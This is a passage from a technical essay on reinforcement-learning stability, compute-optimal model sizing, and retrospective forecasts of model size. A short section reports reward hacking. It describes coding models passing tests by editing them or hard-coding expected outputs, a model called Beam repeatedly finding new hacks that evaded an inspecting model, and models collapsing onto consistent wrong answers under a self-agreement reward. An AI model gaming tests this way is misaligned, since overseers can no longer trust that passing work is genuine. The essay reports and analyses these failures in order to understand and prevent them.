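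The model often trains on answers that an older version of it generated. Beam's median attempt took about 12 minutes, but in about one training step in five, at least one attempt took more than six hours. Reflection kept updating the model while attempts were in progress so that its processors would not have to wait. As a result, the average token came from a version five updates old.

Developers correct for this with an importance weight for each token:

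w = probability under the current model / probability under the model that generated it

They also clip the weight. The contribution of each token to the objective is

min(w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

With ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by 20%. This limits how much one batch of old answers can change the model.

### Loss of variety

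Reinforcement learning makes answers that already succeed more likely, so a model may come to give almost the same answer every time. Researchers measure variety by entropy, which is −Σ p ln p over the possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06. After entropy collapse, all 16 answers to a task may be alike and earn the same reward. The advantages are then zero, and the model has no signal for learning a better approach.

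Clipping can contribute to the collapse. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but one at 90% can rise to 100%. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, therefore raises only the upper limit on the probability ratio, typically to 1.28. This was not enough on its own for a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few processors. The agent's entropy collapsed at step 30, and later attempts made the entropy explode instead.

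Lower entropy does not by itself mean that a run has failed. Entropy fell in all of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, including the most successful. Runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 answers had nearly identical entropy, yet the larger batch gave much better results on other tests. A long run also does not necessarily make a model more predictable overall. Over Beam's run, the average loss on the tokens it generated rose from 0.37 to 0.50, although the loss on final-answer tokens fell from 0.25 to 0.06.

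### Two programs, two probabilities

Developers generate answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate gradients with another. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The importance weights then contain errors even when the current model generated the answers. In an early version of Khatri and colleagues' recipe, using 32-bit numbers for the model's last layer in both programs raised the estimated best achievable success rate from 52% to 61%.

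A developer can also correct for the mismatch by weighting each token by

k = probability in the training program / probability in the generating program

This is right on average, but a few tokens can dominate the update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated an upper bound on the gradient's error for a mixture-of-experts model. Exact correction made the bound more than 20 times larger than no correction at all. Most remedies therefore accept some bias in return for less noise. Suppose the training program gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the generating program gives it 0.001:

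| Method | Weight | Weight in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact correction | k | 400 |
| Truncation, with a cap of 2 | min(k, 2) | 2 |
| IcePop | k if it is between 0.5 and 5, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated truncation, with λ = 1 | min(k, 1 + λ(1 − p)), where p is the training program's probability | 1.6 |

Yu and colleagues proposed the last method, which sets a tighter cap for tokens the model is confident about. It had the best average score on five mathematics tests with each of the three models they tried. Inclusion AI used IcePop to train Ring-1T, a model with a trillion total parameters. Its report, *Every Step Evolves* (2025), includes a proof that, under certain conditions, the mismatch grows by at least a fixed proportion at every step. Growth of 1% per step would multiply the mismatch by about 20 after 300 steps.

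That result suggests that rounding is only part of the problem. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as an optimisation failure that worsens as gradients become noisier. Its remedy is to cut the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, an early sign of instability. This kept training stable and reduced the mismatch without changing the number format.

### Changing experts

Mixture-of-experts models suffer more from the mismatch because the router either selects an expert or doesn't. If it scores two experts at 0.501 and 0.500, a small rounding difference can send the token to the other one, and every later layer receives a different signal. Yu and colleagues found that these routing disagreements made extreme mismatches much more common. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies the disagreements as the main source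 of instability in these models.

Updates also change which experts the model selects. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) studied a 48-layer model with 30 billion total parameters. A single update changed about 10% of the experts selected for the same answer.

The usual remedy, routing replay, records the experts used during generation and makes the training program use them again. Reflection combined it with a frozen router and 32-bit numbers in sensitive parts of the network. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes replay with truncated importance weights. But according to *PR2* (2026), the recorded choices become outdated after a few updates. *Router Drift Control* (2026) adds that replay changes the gradient, because the current model would have chosen other experts, and proposes filtering based on how far the routing has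 drifted.

### Weighting whole answers

Zheng and colleagues blame GRPO's token-level weights for the instability. The reward applies to a whole answer, but each weight depends on one sampled token, so the noise builds up over long answers. Their method, GSPO, uses a single ratio for the answer:

s = (probability of the answer under the current model / probability under the old model)^(1/number of tokens)

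They clipped this ratio at an upper limit of 1.0004. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, tripling the probability of one token gives s = 1.00011, which is within the limit. Making every token 0.1% more likely gives s = 1.001, which is above the limit, so a good answer that has changed this much no longer affects the update. GSPO discarded about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO but learned faster, and it didn't need routing replay.

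The explanation for GSPO's result is less certain than the result itself. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that token-level weights approximate the ratio for the whole answer, before GSPO's adjustment for length, as long as the model being trained is close to the one that generated the answers. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.01% more likely, the true ratio is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. If each becomes 0.3% more likely, the true ratio is 20 and the approximation is 4. By this account, token-level weights are sound if developers train on answers from a recent enough version of the model. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that GSPO performed about the same without importance weights, so clipping may be the main reason it works.

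Several of Khatri and colleagues' GSPO runs also diverged. Restarting from a stable checkpoint rescued a model with 8 billion parameters, but repeated restarts failed for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. They found no bug that would explain this, and preferred CISPO, a method that truncates token-level weights. Zheng and colleagues found that returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings often did not rescue GRPO runs either. In pretraining, going back far enough usually gets a run past a spike. The stability reading therefore has weaker support in reinforcement learning, where developers can't count on this way of recovering.

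### Higher reward without better work

Training can also be smooth but optimise for the wrong goal. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A coding model can pass its tests by editing them or hard-coding the expected outputs, which is a form of reward hacking. Reflection tested Beam's code in a separate environment, removed traces of the solution from the files Beam could see, and had another model inspect solutions that passed. If that model detected a hack, the attempt earned no more than a failed one. Reflection had to update the inspecting model's instructions during the run because Beam kept finding new hacks.

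A reward that seems harmless can also damage a model. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tested rewards meant to shorten a model's reasoning. Every penalty on the length of wrong answers, however small, eventually led to very short reasoning and lower accuracy. This makes sense because a model that can't solve a problem can still increase its reward by giving a shorter wrong answer. Removing the penalty prevented the main failure but did not guarantee stability.

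*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examined models rewarded for agreeing with their own most common answer. Such a model can earn full reward by consistently giving the same wrong answer. A Llama model trained this way straight after pretraining collapsed by step 40, while one that was first fine-tuned on examples improved for a time before collapsing. The first model started with higher entropy, so high initial entropy alone was not enough to prevent collapse.

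Reward hacking resembles overfitting, but the model does bad work even on the training tasks. Adding tasks of the same kind would not help if their scoring had the same flaw, and weight decay would not help either.

### Khatri and colleagues' scaling study

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which methods keep improving as compute grows. They measured the success rate R on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each run:

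R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

Here C is compute in GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting success rate and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. For their largest run, R_max was 0.645, C_mid was 10,909 GPU-hours and b was 1.70. On this curve, the model makes 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. A curve fitted to the first half of this run predicted the second half well.

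Several changes raised the ceiling, by more than the margin of error of about 0.02:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit last layer, in an early recipe | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Answer limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Batch of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

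Replacing DAPO's objective with CISPO or GSPO also raised the ceiling substantially in the early recipe. Other choices, including how to average the loss over answers, how to scale the advantages and whether to penalise length, mainly affected speed. The paper describes continuous updates to the generating program as a gain in speed in its main text, but in an appendix it says they also raise the ceiling.

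Small experiments can mislead here, as they can with optimisers. Smaller batches and shorter answers did better at first and then fell behind. But when Khatri and colleagues reversed the choices in their final recipe one at a time, most performance ceilings stayed within the margin of error. The choices seem to compensate for one another, so a low ceiling may reflect several unsolved training problems rather than the limit of any one method.

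The ceilings are also hard to establish before a run approaches them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a formula with no ceiling, in which success rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, and both fitted the runs closely. Predictions were reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Reflection saw no plateau in Beam's run, though it introduced harder programming tasks near the end.

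### Small disturbances

In January 2026, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, tested how training responds to deliberate disturbances. They used four reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, TRPO, SAC and TD3, on simulated robot-control tasks, and also pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million parameters. In all there were about 4,400 runs. The disturbances, mostly applied 20–40% of the way through training, were of four kinds:

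- changes to the optimiser, such as a learning rate ten times higher for ten steps
- changes to the data, such as masking 5% of the tokens
- noise in the weights, or resetting a layer
- errors in the training signal, such as noisy rewards or gradients with the wrong sign.

They counted a run as collapsed if its performance fell more than two standard deviations below its earlier level and stayed there for 100 steps. On a task in which a simulated animal learns to run, briefly raising the learning rate made PPO collapse permanently, while SAC and TD3 continued normally. All three had been performing about equally well beforehand, so good performance doesn't guarantee that a run can survive a disturbance.

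The result is relevant to language models because GRPO derives from PPO and keeps its clipping. SAC and TD3 store up to a million past experiences and reuse them, which may be why a few bad updates did them less damage. But the study included no reinforcement learning on language models, and a sudden tenfold rise in the learning rate is a severe test. The study shows that this kind of training can fail irreversibly, but not how often it would in a well-run project.

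### Whether size makes training less stable

Among models of similar design, the larger ones have mostly been easier to train. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under four kinds of reward, and the largest learned fastest and most smoothly with each. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable when 10–15% of answers ran past the length limit. With their final recipe, that share stayed below 5% for most of the smaller model's run and below 2% throughout the run of the larger model, Scout. Larger models may be better at finishing within the limit.

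*TRIAGE* (2026) provides less clear evidence for the same conclusion. When researchers trained with 4-bit numbers and no correction, a model with 4 billion parameters became unstable after about 300 steps, and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters did so after about 700. The two models differ in design as well as size. However, Zhang and colleagues report that larger GPT-2 models were more fragile when they disturbed the optimiser, though they tested this in pretraining rather than reinforcement learning.

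The largest models have the advantages of size, but they also use mixtures of experts and produce very long answers, both of which are sources of instability. Beam is the best evidence that developers can manage this combination, though it is a single published success. The size of its gradients stayed in a narrow range throughout the run, with a median of 0.0017 and a 99th percentile of 0.0030. Reflection used most of the available remedies together, so we cannot tell which ones were necessary.

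On this evidence, the stability reading holds for reinforcement learning at the scale of Beam, but with less certainty than for pretraining. Many of the remedies date only from 2025 and 2026, and researchers still disagree about why they work.

The efficiency reading is harder to defend. A developer with a poor optimiser in pretraining can make up for the wasted compute by buying more. But if the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues estimated are real, no amount of compute can make up for a poor reinforcement learning recipe. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the budget, two developers with equal resources could end up with models of very different ability.

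Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so developers still have a reason to start this stage with a larger model despite the instability.

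## How compute, data and running costs set the size of a model

Even if training runs never failed, a developer would still have to choose a model size. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a fixed compute budget can train a large network on little text or a small one on a lot. The lowest loss lies somewhere in between.

### The compute-optimal size

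Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because even a perfect model could not predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, which covers both too little text and too few training steps. The constants therefore depend on the training method, so a better optimiser would change them.

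To find the best size for a given budget, replace D with C/(6N):

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last one rises. At the lowest point their slopes cancel, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. Solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, so the number of parameters and the number of training tokens both grow with the square root of compute. The number of tokens per parameter then stays fixed at (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that when α is about 0.35, B must be about 2.85 times A to give the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

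With D = 20N, the budget is C = 120N², so N = √(C/120):

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3.15 × 10²³ (GPT-3's budget) | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than three times the optimal number for its compute budget. OpenAI built it when the best available rule for choosing a model's size favoured networks much larger than that optimum.

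### Two rules for growth

That rule came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so most of any increase in compute should go into a larger network. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

A hundredfold increase in compute makes the best network 29 times larger under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, but only 10 times larger if the exponent is 0.5. A forecaster starting from 290 billion parameters at 10²⁵ FLOP would expect 8.4 trillion parameters at 10²⁷ FLOP under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, and 2.9 trillion with an exponent of 0.5.

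Kaplan and colleagues knew that their rule had to fail eventually, because it increased the amount of text too slowly as compute grew. At some point, the loss they predicted from compute would be lower than a model could reach with that little text. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Microsoft and Nvidia later used almost exactly that much compute to train MT-NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, on only 270 billion tokens.

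Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget. The best size is less certain, because the team's estimates for this budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters and they trained no other models at that scale.

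### Why the rules differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, with the rate falling to zero over about 130 billion tokens. They took the losses for shorter runs from partway through longer ones, before the rate had fallen much. Those losses were higher than short runs would have reached with schedules matched to their length.

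Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by reproducing the older result and then correcting it one step at a time. These are their exponents on one of two datasets:

| Set-up | Exponent | Growth in size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 | 47-fold |
| Last layer counted | 0.71 | 26-fold |
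| Warm-up also shortened for small models | 0.60 | 16-fold |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.57 | 14-fold |
| Batch size and optimiser settings tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 10-fold |

The first exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues also started from a higher figure, 0.88, and then lowered it to 0.73 by estimating how much compute smaller batches would have saved.

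The largest correction in the table comes from counting the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when they calculated compute. That layer accounts for about 10% of the computation in the larger models Porian and colleagues trained and about 90% in the smallest. Leaving it out made small models seem much smaller and seem to need much less computation than they did, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did.

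The warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every size of model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 20 million parameters needs only 400 million tokens, so it would have finished training a quarter of the way through its warm-up. Small models so did better if they trained for longer than they should have needed to. This made the best amount of text seem too large at small budgets, so it appeared to grow slowly as budgets rose. The batch size was also too large for small models, which got through their text in a few hundred steps.

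Learning-rate decay, the explanation first proposed, hardly affected the exponent. Matching the decay to each run lowered the loss but changed the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 without any decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also found that the schedule made little difference, but they attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from vectors, because this made their trends cleaner. When Pearce and Song removed the same parameters from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and simulated models of the sizes in the older study, the exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They were explaining the adjusted figure of 0.73, which already allowed for the oversized batches, so the two accounts conflict less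 than they seem to. The accounts differ mainly over the warm-up, which Pearce and Song did not consider.

Training settings that were poor only for small networks changed the slope of the line that developers used to choose model sizes. They extended that line to networks more than a hundred times larger than any Kaplan and colleagues had trained. An optimisation problem in models small enough to fit on a laptop therefore helped make the largest models in the world too big, without any large training run having to fail.

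*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures the compute wasted by such a mistake as the ratio of the compute a model used to the compute a model of the best size would need for the same loss. With the corrected constants given below, this ratio is about 1.6 for GPT-3 and 3 for MT-NLG. The waste was growing with the compute budget, which would count against the resource reading, but choosing N and D differently was enough to correct it, without any new method.

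### How certain the ratio is

One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates was itself the victim of an optimisation error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the constants in the loss formula did not fit them. The routine that adjusted the five constants had stopped too early. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The corrected formula is

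L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

It gives an exponent of 0.51 and, at 10²⁵ FLOP, a best model size of about 310 billion parameters, with 17 training tokens per parameter. This agrees well with the simple rule.

At larger budgets, the answer depends more on the shape of the formula. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the last two terms to a further power, also fitted to the data. As compute grows, the best ratio of tokens to parameters then moves further from the original formula's prediction. At the compute of the largest current runs, the two ratios differ 100-fold, which means a tenfold difference in model size for the same budget. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore well supported around Chinchilla's scale but is an extrapolation beyond it.

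### The cost of serving users

The compute-optimal size minimises the cost of training and ignores everything afterwards. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP for each token it processes, so a smaller network saves money every time someone uses it. The corrected formula shows what that saving costs in training. All three of these models would reach the same loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per token when running |
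|---|---|---|---|
| 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 156 billion | 13.5 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 78 billion | 95 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |

Halving the model's size adds only about 26% to the training compute. Running the smaller model saves that much compute once users have put about 8 trillion tokens through it. Halving the size again is much harder to justify, because the savings offset the extra training compute only after about 200 trillion tokens. A model with fewer than about 46 billion parameters could not reach this loss with any amount of training text.

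Many open models are smaller than the compute-optimal size because smaller models are cheaper to run, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for deliberately overtraining models such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which it puts at about 1,900 training tokens per parameter.

Reasoning and repeated attempts favour even smaller models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fixes the compute available for answering a question and lets the model make as many attempts as that compute allows. A model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the compute that a model with 70 billion uses for one. If the large model succeeds 50% of the time and each of the small model's attempts has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the ten will be correct 65% of the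 time. When the paper includes repeated attempts in the scaling law, the best models are far smaller and train on far more text than the usual rule recommends. The argument is strongest for tasks such as coding, where a program can check the answers, because the correct attempt still has to be identified.

A constant amount of overtraining is easy to account for in forecasts. A developer who always uses 500 tokens per parameter instead of 20 builds a network a fifth of the size at every budget, but size still grows with the square root of compute. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) finds that loss also falls with compute at the same rate as it does without overtraining, but from a higher starting point. If the ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising, size will grow more slowly than the square root of compute.

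### Mixture-of-experts models

Because extra experts add almost no computation per token, total parameter counts now far exceed active ones, as in two models that DeepSeek released in 2026. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the size of the smaller one, V4-Flash, and haiqwa's *The Big Picture* gives the number of training tokens for both. The last column applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to the same compute.

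| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Best size for an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 160 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 140 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 280 billion |

The total parameter counts are two to six times the ordinary optimum, while the active counts are 5 to 11 times below it. A forecaster in 2022 who knew DeepSeek's exact budget and applied Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would have predicted a size for V4-Pro that was almost six times too low for its total count and almost six times too high for its active count. A developer also does not always train the largest model it can. DeepSeek had the text and compute for V4-Pro, but it also trained the smaller V4-Flash, on nearly as much text with a quarter of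 the compute.

If extra experts require so little computation, something else must stop developers from adding them indefinitely. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) at Amazon fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed amount of computation, the predicted loss kept falling as the share of inactive parameters rose to 98.5%, the highest share the law covers, so loss alone gave no reason to stop adding experts within that range.

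The limit came from the hardware. What a cluster delivers is roughly

useful compute = peak compute × utilisation × share of time spent training

where utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs. A model with more experts takes up more memory, and its chips spend more time sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results, so utilisation falls. Sarkar and colleagues worked this out for four servers running for five days. Models with more than 96% of their parameters inactive could no longer finish the planned computation in time. When each model trained only on as many tokens as the cluster could process, the best one had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the one with the most inactive parameters.

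*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) instead finds that loss is lowest at a particular level of sparsity, even before hardware is considered, based on a law fitted to models with up to 9 billion total parameters. Either way, there is a limit to useful sparsity, and current developers seem to have settled on similar levels. According to Kimi, Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which leaves 96% inactive. Kimi K2 and V4-Pro leave 97% inactive.

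*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged. If those conditions hold in practice, the switch to mixtures of experts produced a large, one-time increase in total parameter counts, and further growth will again be limited by compute.

### The stock of text

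Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of training text has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. At the growth rates that Kim and colleagues cite, the text needed would double every year while the supply of web text barely grew. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens roughly indicate how much data a well-funded developer can gather, though some of them may be repeated or machine-written. At 20 tokens per parameter, they would support an ordinary model with 1.65 trillion parameters. Training on them for four epochs, which reduces quality only slightly, would be equivalent to using about 120 trillion fresh tokens, enough for about 6 trillion parameters. That training run would take roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 500 times the compute of V4-Pro.

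A developer with more compute than that can still build a larger network, but will gain less from it. With the text fixed at 33 trillion fresh tokens, the corrected formula predicts that increasing the network from 1.65 to 16.5 trillion parameters lowers the loss by 0.015. An infinitely large network would lower it by only another 0.012.

A shortage of text also makes it harder to keep models small. At 10²⁷ FLOP, training a network with 580 billion parameters on 500 tokens per parameter would take about 290 trillion tokens. Without that much text, the developer has to repeat what there is, leave compute unused or train a larger network than running costs would justify. Lovelace and colleagues found some evidence for this in small experiments, where the larger of two models did better when text was limited.

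### Moving data between chips

Large training runs use tens of thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a run can be if it has to finish in three months. They based the calculation on Nvidia's H100 processors, which were current at the time.

Their absolute limit comes from delays that extra chips cannot remove. In their simplified network, each layer performs two matrix multiplications on the forward pass and two on the backward pass, one after another. Each takes at least 9 millionths of a second, including communication, so a step through 100 layers takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second. With 20 tokens per parameter and a batch of b tokens, training takes 20N/b steps. The whole run therefore lasts at least

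time = (20N/b) × 4 × layers × delay

With a batch of 4 million tokens and a three-month training run, this limits the model to about 440 trillion parameters, which corresponds to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP of training compute.

In the simulations, utilisation began to fall well below the absolute limit, at around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Splitting the work among more chips leaves each one with smaller multiplications, until it spends more time waiting for data than calculating. A compute-optimal ordinary model of that budget has about 13 trillion parameters and needs 260 trillion tokens, so text would probably run short first. Cost also becomes a constraint before the absolute limit. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

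Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their figures are uncertain by a factor of 10 to 100, mainly because the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. If the usable batch grows with compute as quickly as DeepSeek's early measurements suggested, utilisation falls at 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Better interconnects, by comparison, might raise the limit by a factor of 100.

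The size of the largest feasible model therefore depends partly on how large a batch the optimiser can tolerate. Khona and colleagues' standard batch of 25 million tokens is about six times the one in this calculation, and using it would raise the absolute limit about 39-fold for an ordinary model of the same depth. Overtraining lowers the limit because a small network trained on a lot of text needs more steps in sequence. At 500 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the limit falls by a factor of 25, to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

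## Forecasts of model size and what happened

Between 2020 and 2022, several researchers predicted how large neural networks would become, or how large one would have to be to match the human brain. Nearly all of them assumed that developers would be able to train any network they could afford. Some trends from those years, if extended to 2026, give sizes that are far too high, but failed training runs contributed little to this error.

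### Estimates based on the brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute training "transformative" AI would take (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). She gave most weight to a comparison with the brain, which she thought performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Her central guess was that a transformative network would need ten times as much.

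To turn this into a size, she assumed that developers would scale up the architectures of 2020. Such networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a network working at human speed might process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Each parameter would therefore account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second, and

parameters = 10¹⁶ / (FLOP per parameter per second)

The result is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, or 300 trillion, slightly fewer than the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in the brain. That is about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 has, so the estimate relies on the stability reading holding for networks far larger than any trained by then.

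Training compute also depends on how much data it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* calls the effective horizon length. This might be a single token for predicting text, but years of experience for a task like running a company. Cotra's median estimates ranged from 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones.

No developer is known to have tried to train a network with 300 trillion parameters, so that number is untested. Cotra used it to forecast a date centred on the 2050s, which now looks about 20 years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective. She was nearly right about spending and the price of compute, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. She expected efficiency to improve by about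 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Over five years, those rates produce gains of about 3.7-fold and 240-fold.

This error is relevant to the efficiency reading, because a forecaster who believed in 2020 that training methods were close to the best possible would have made the same mistake or a larger one. But algorithmic progress also includes better architectures, data and choices of model size, so it doesn't show how far the optimisers were from their limit.

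*Fermi estimate of future training runs* bases its range of 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP on the assumption that a dollar, which bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, will buy 10¹⁹ to 10²³ within 20 to 50 years. It also estimates how large a network would have to be to do anything the brain can do in one second. On the estimates it uses, one second of brain activity takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which at 10 FLOP per parameter gives 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters. The essay treats the brain as a network trained until further training no longer helps. Efficient training stops sooner, so a network trained that way has to be about twice as large to match the brain, or 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters. These are upper bounds, and the essay predicts that many tasks will need far fewer parameters.

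According to a note from mid-2022, the essay does not take Chinchilla into account, but this omission has a limited effect. In the essay's formula, model size grows as compute to a power between 0.5 and 0.67, depending on the task, and Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to a power of 0.5. The formula does start too high, since it gives 127 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute budget, while the rule gives 51 billion. But under the rule, 10²⁸ FLOP is still enough for an ordinary model with 9 trillion parameters, which is above the lower brain estimate, and 10³⁴ FLOP is enough for one with 9,000 trillion, about half the upper estimate.

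It is too early to judge the forecast of training compute, because only five of the 20 to 50 years have passed. By the formula 6ND, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousandth of the low end of the forecast range. Kimi K3 has more total parameters than the lower brain estimate, but it activates so few of them that it performs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a fiftieth of the lowest estimate for one second of brain activity.

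An estimate from 2022 compared brains and models more directly by counting each synapse as one parameter. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 16 trillion parameters, and the estimate for the whole brain was 10 to 30 trillion. The areas that handle language had 400 to 700 billion, about as many as PaLM, which suggested that language models were already close to the human level at predicting text. The estimate was meant to be accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100. By the same count, a human-level hearing system would need about a trillion parameters, but OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, came close to human accuracy at transcription with about a billion.

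This comparison came with a forecast that networks could grow by a few more factors of ten within a decade, with no fundamental obstacle. Developers are now planning models at the bottom of the range of 10 to 30 trillion total parameters. The cost estimate of $100 million to $1 billion for a brain-sized network is less convincing, because it was based on cost rising in proportion to size. When training text grows in proportion to size, compute rises with the square of the parameter count, so a network 100 times as large as GPT-3 would take about 10,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size.

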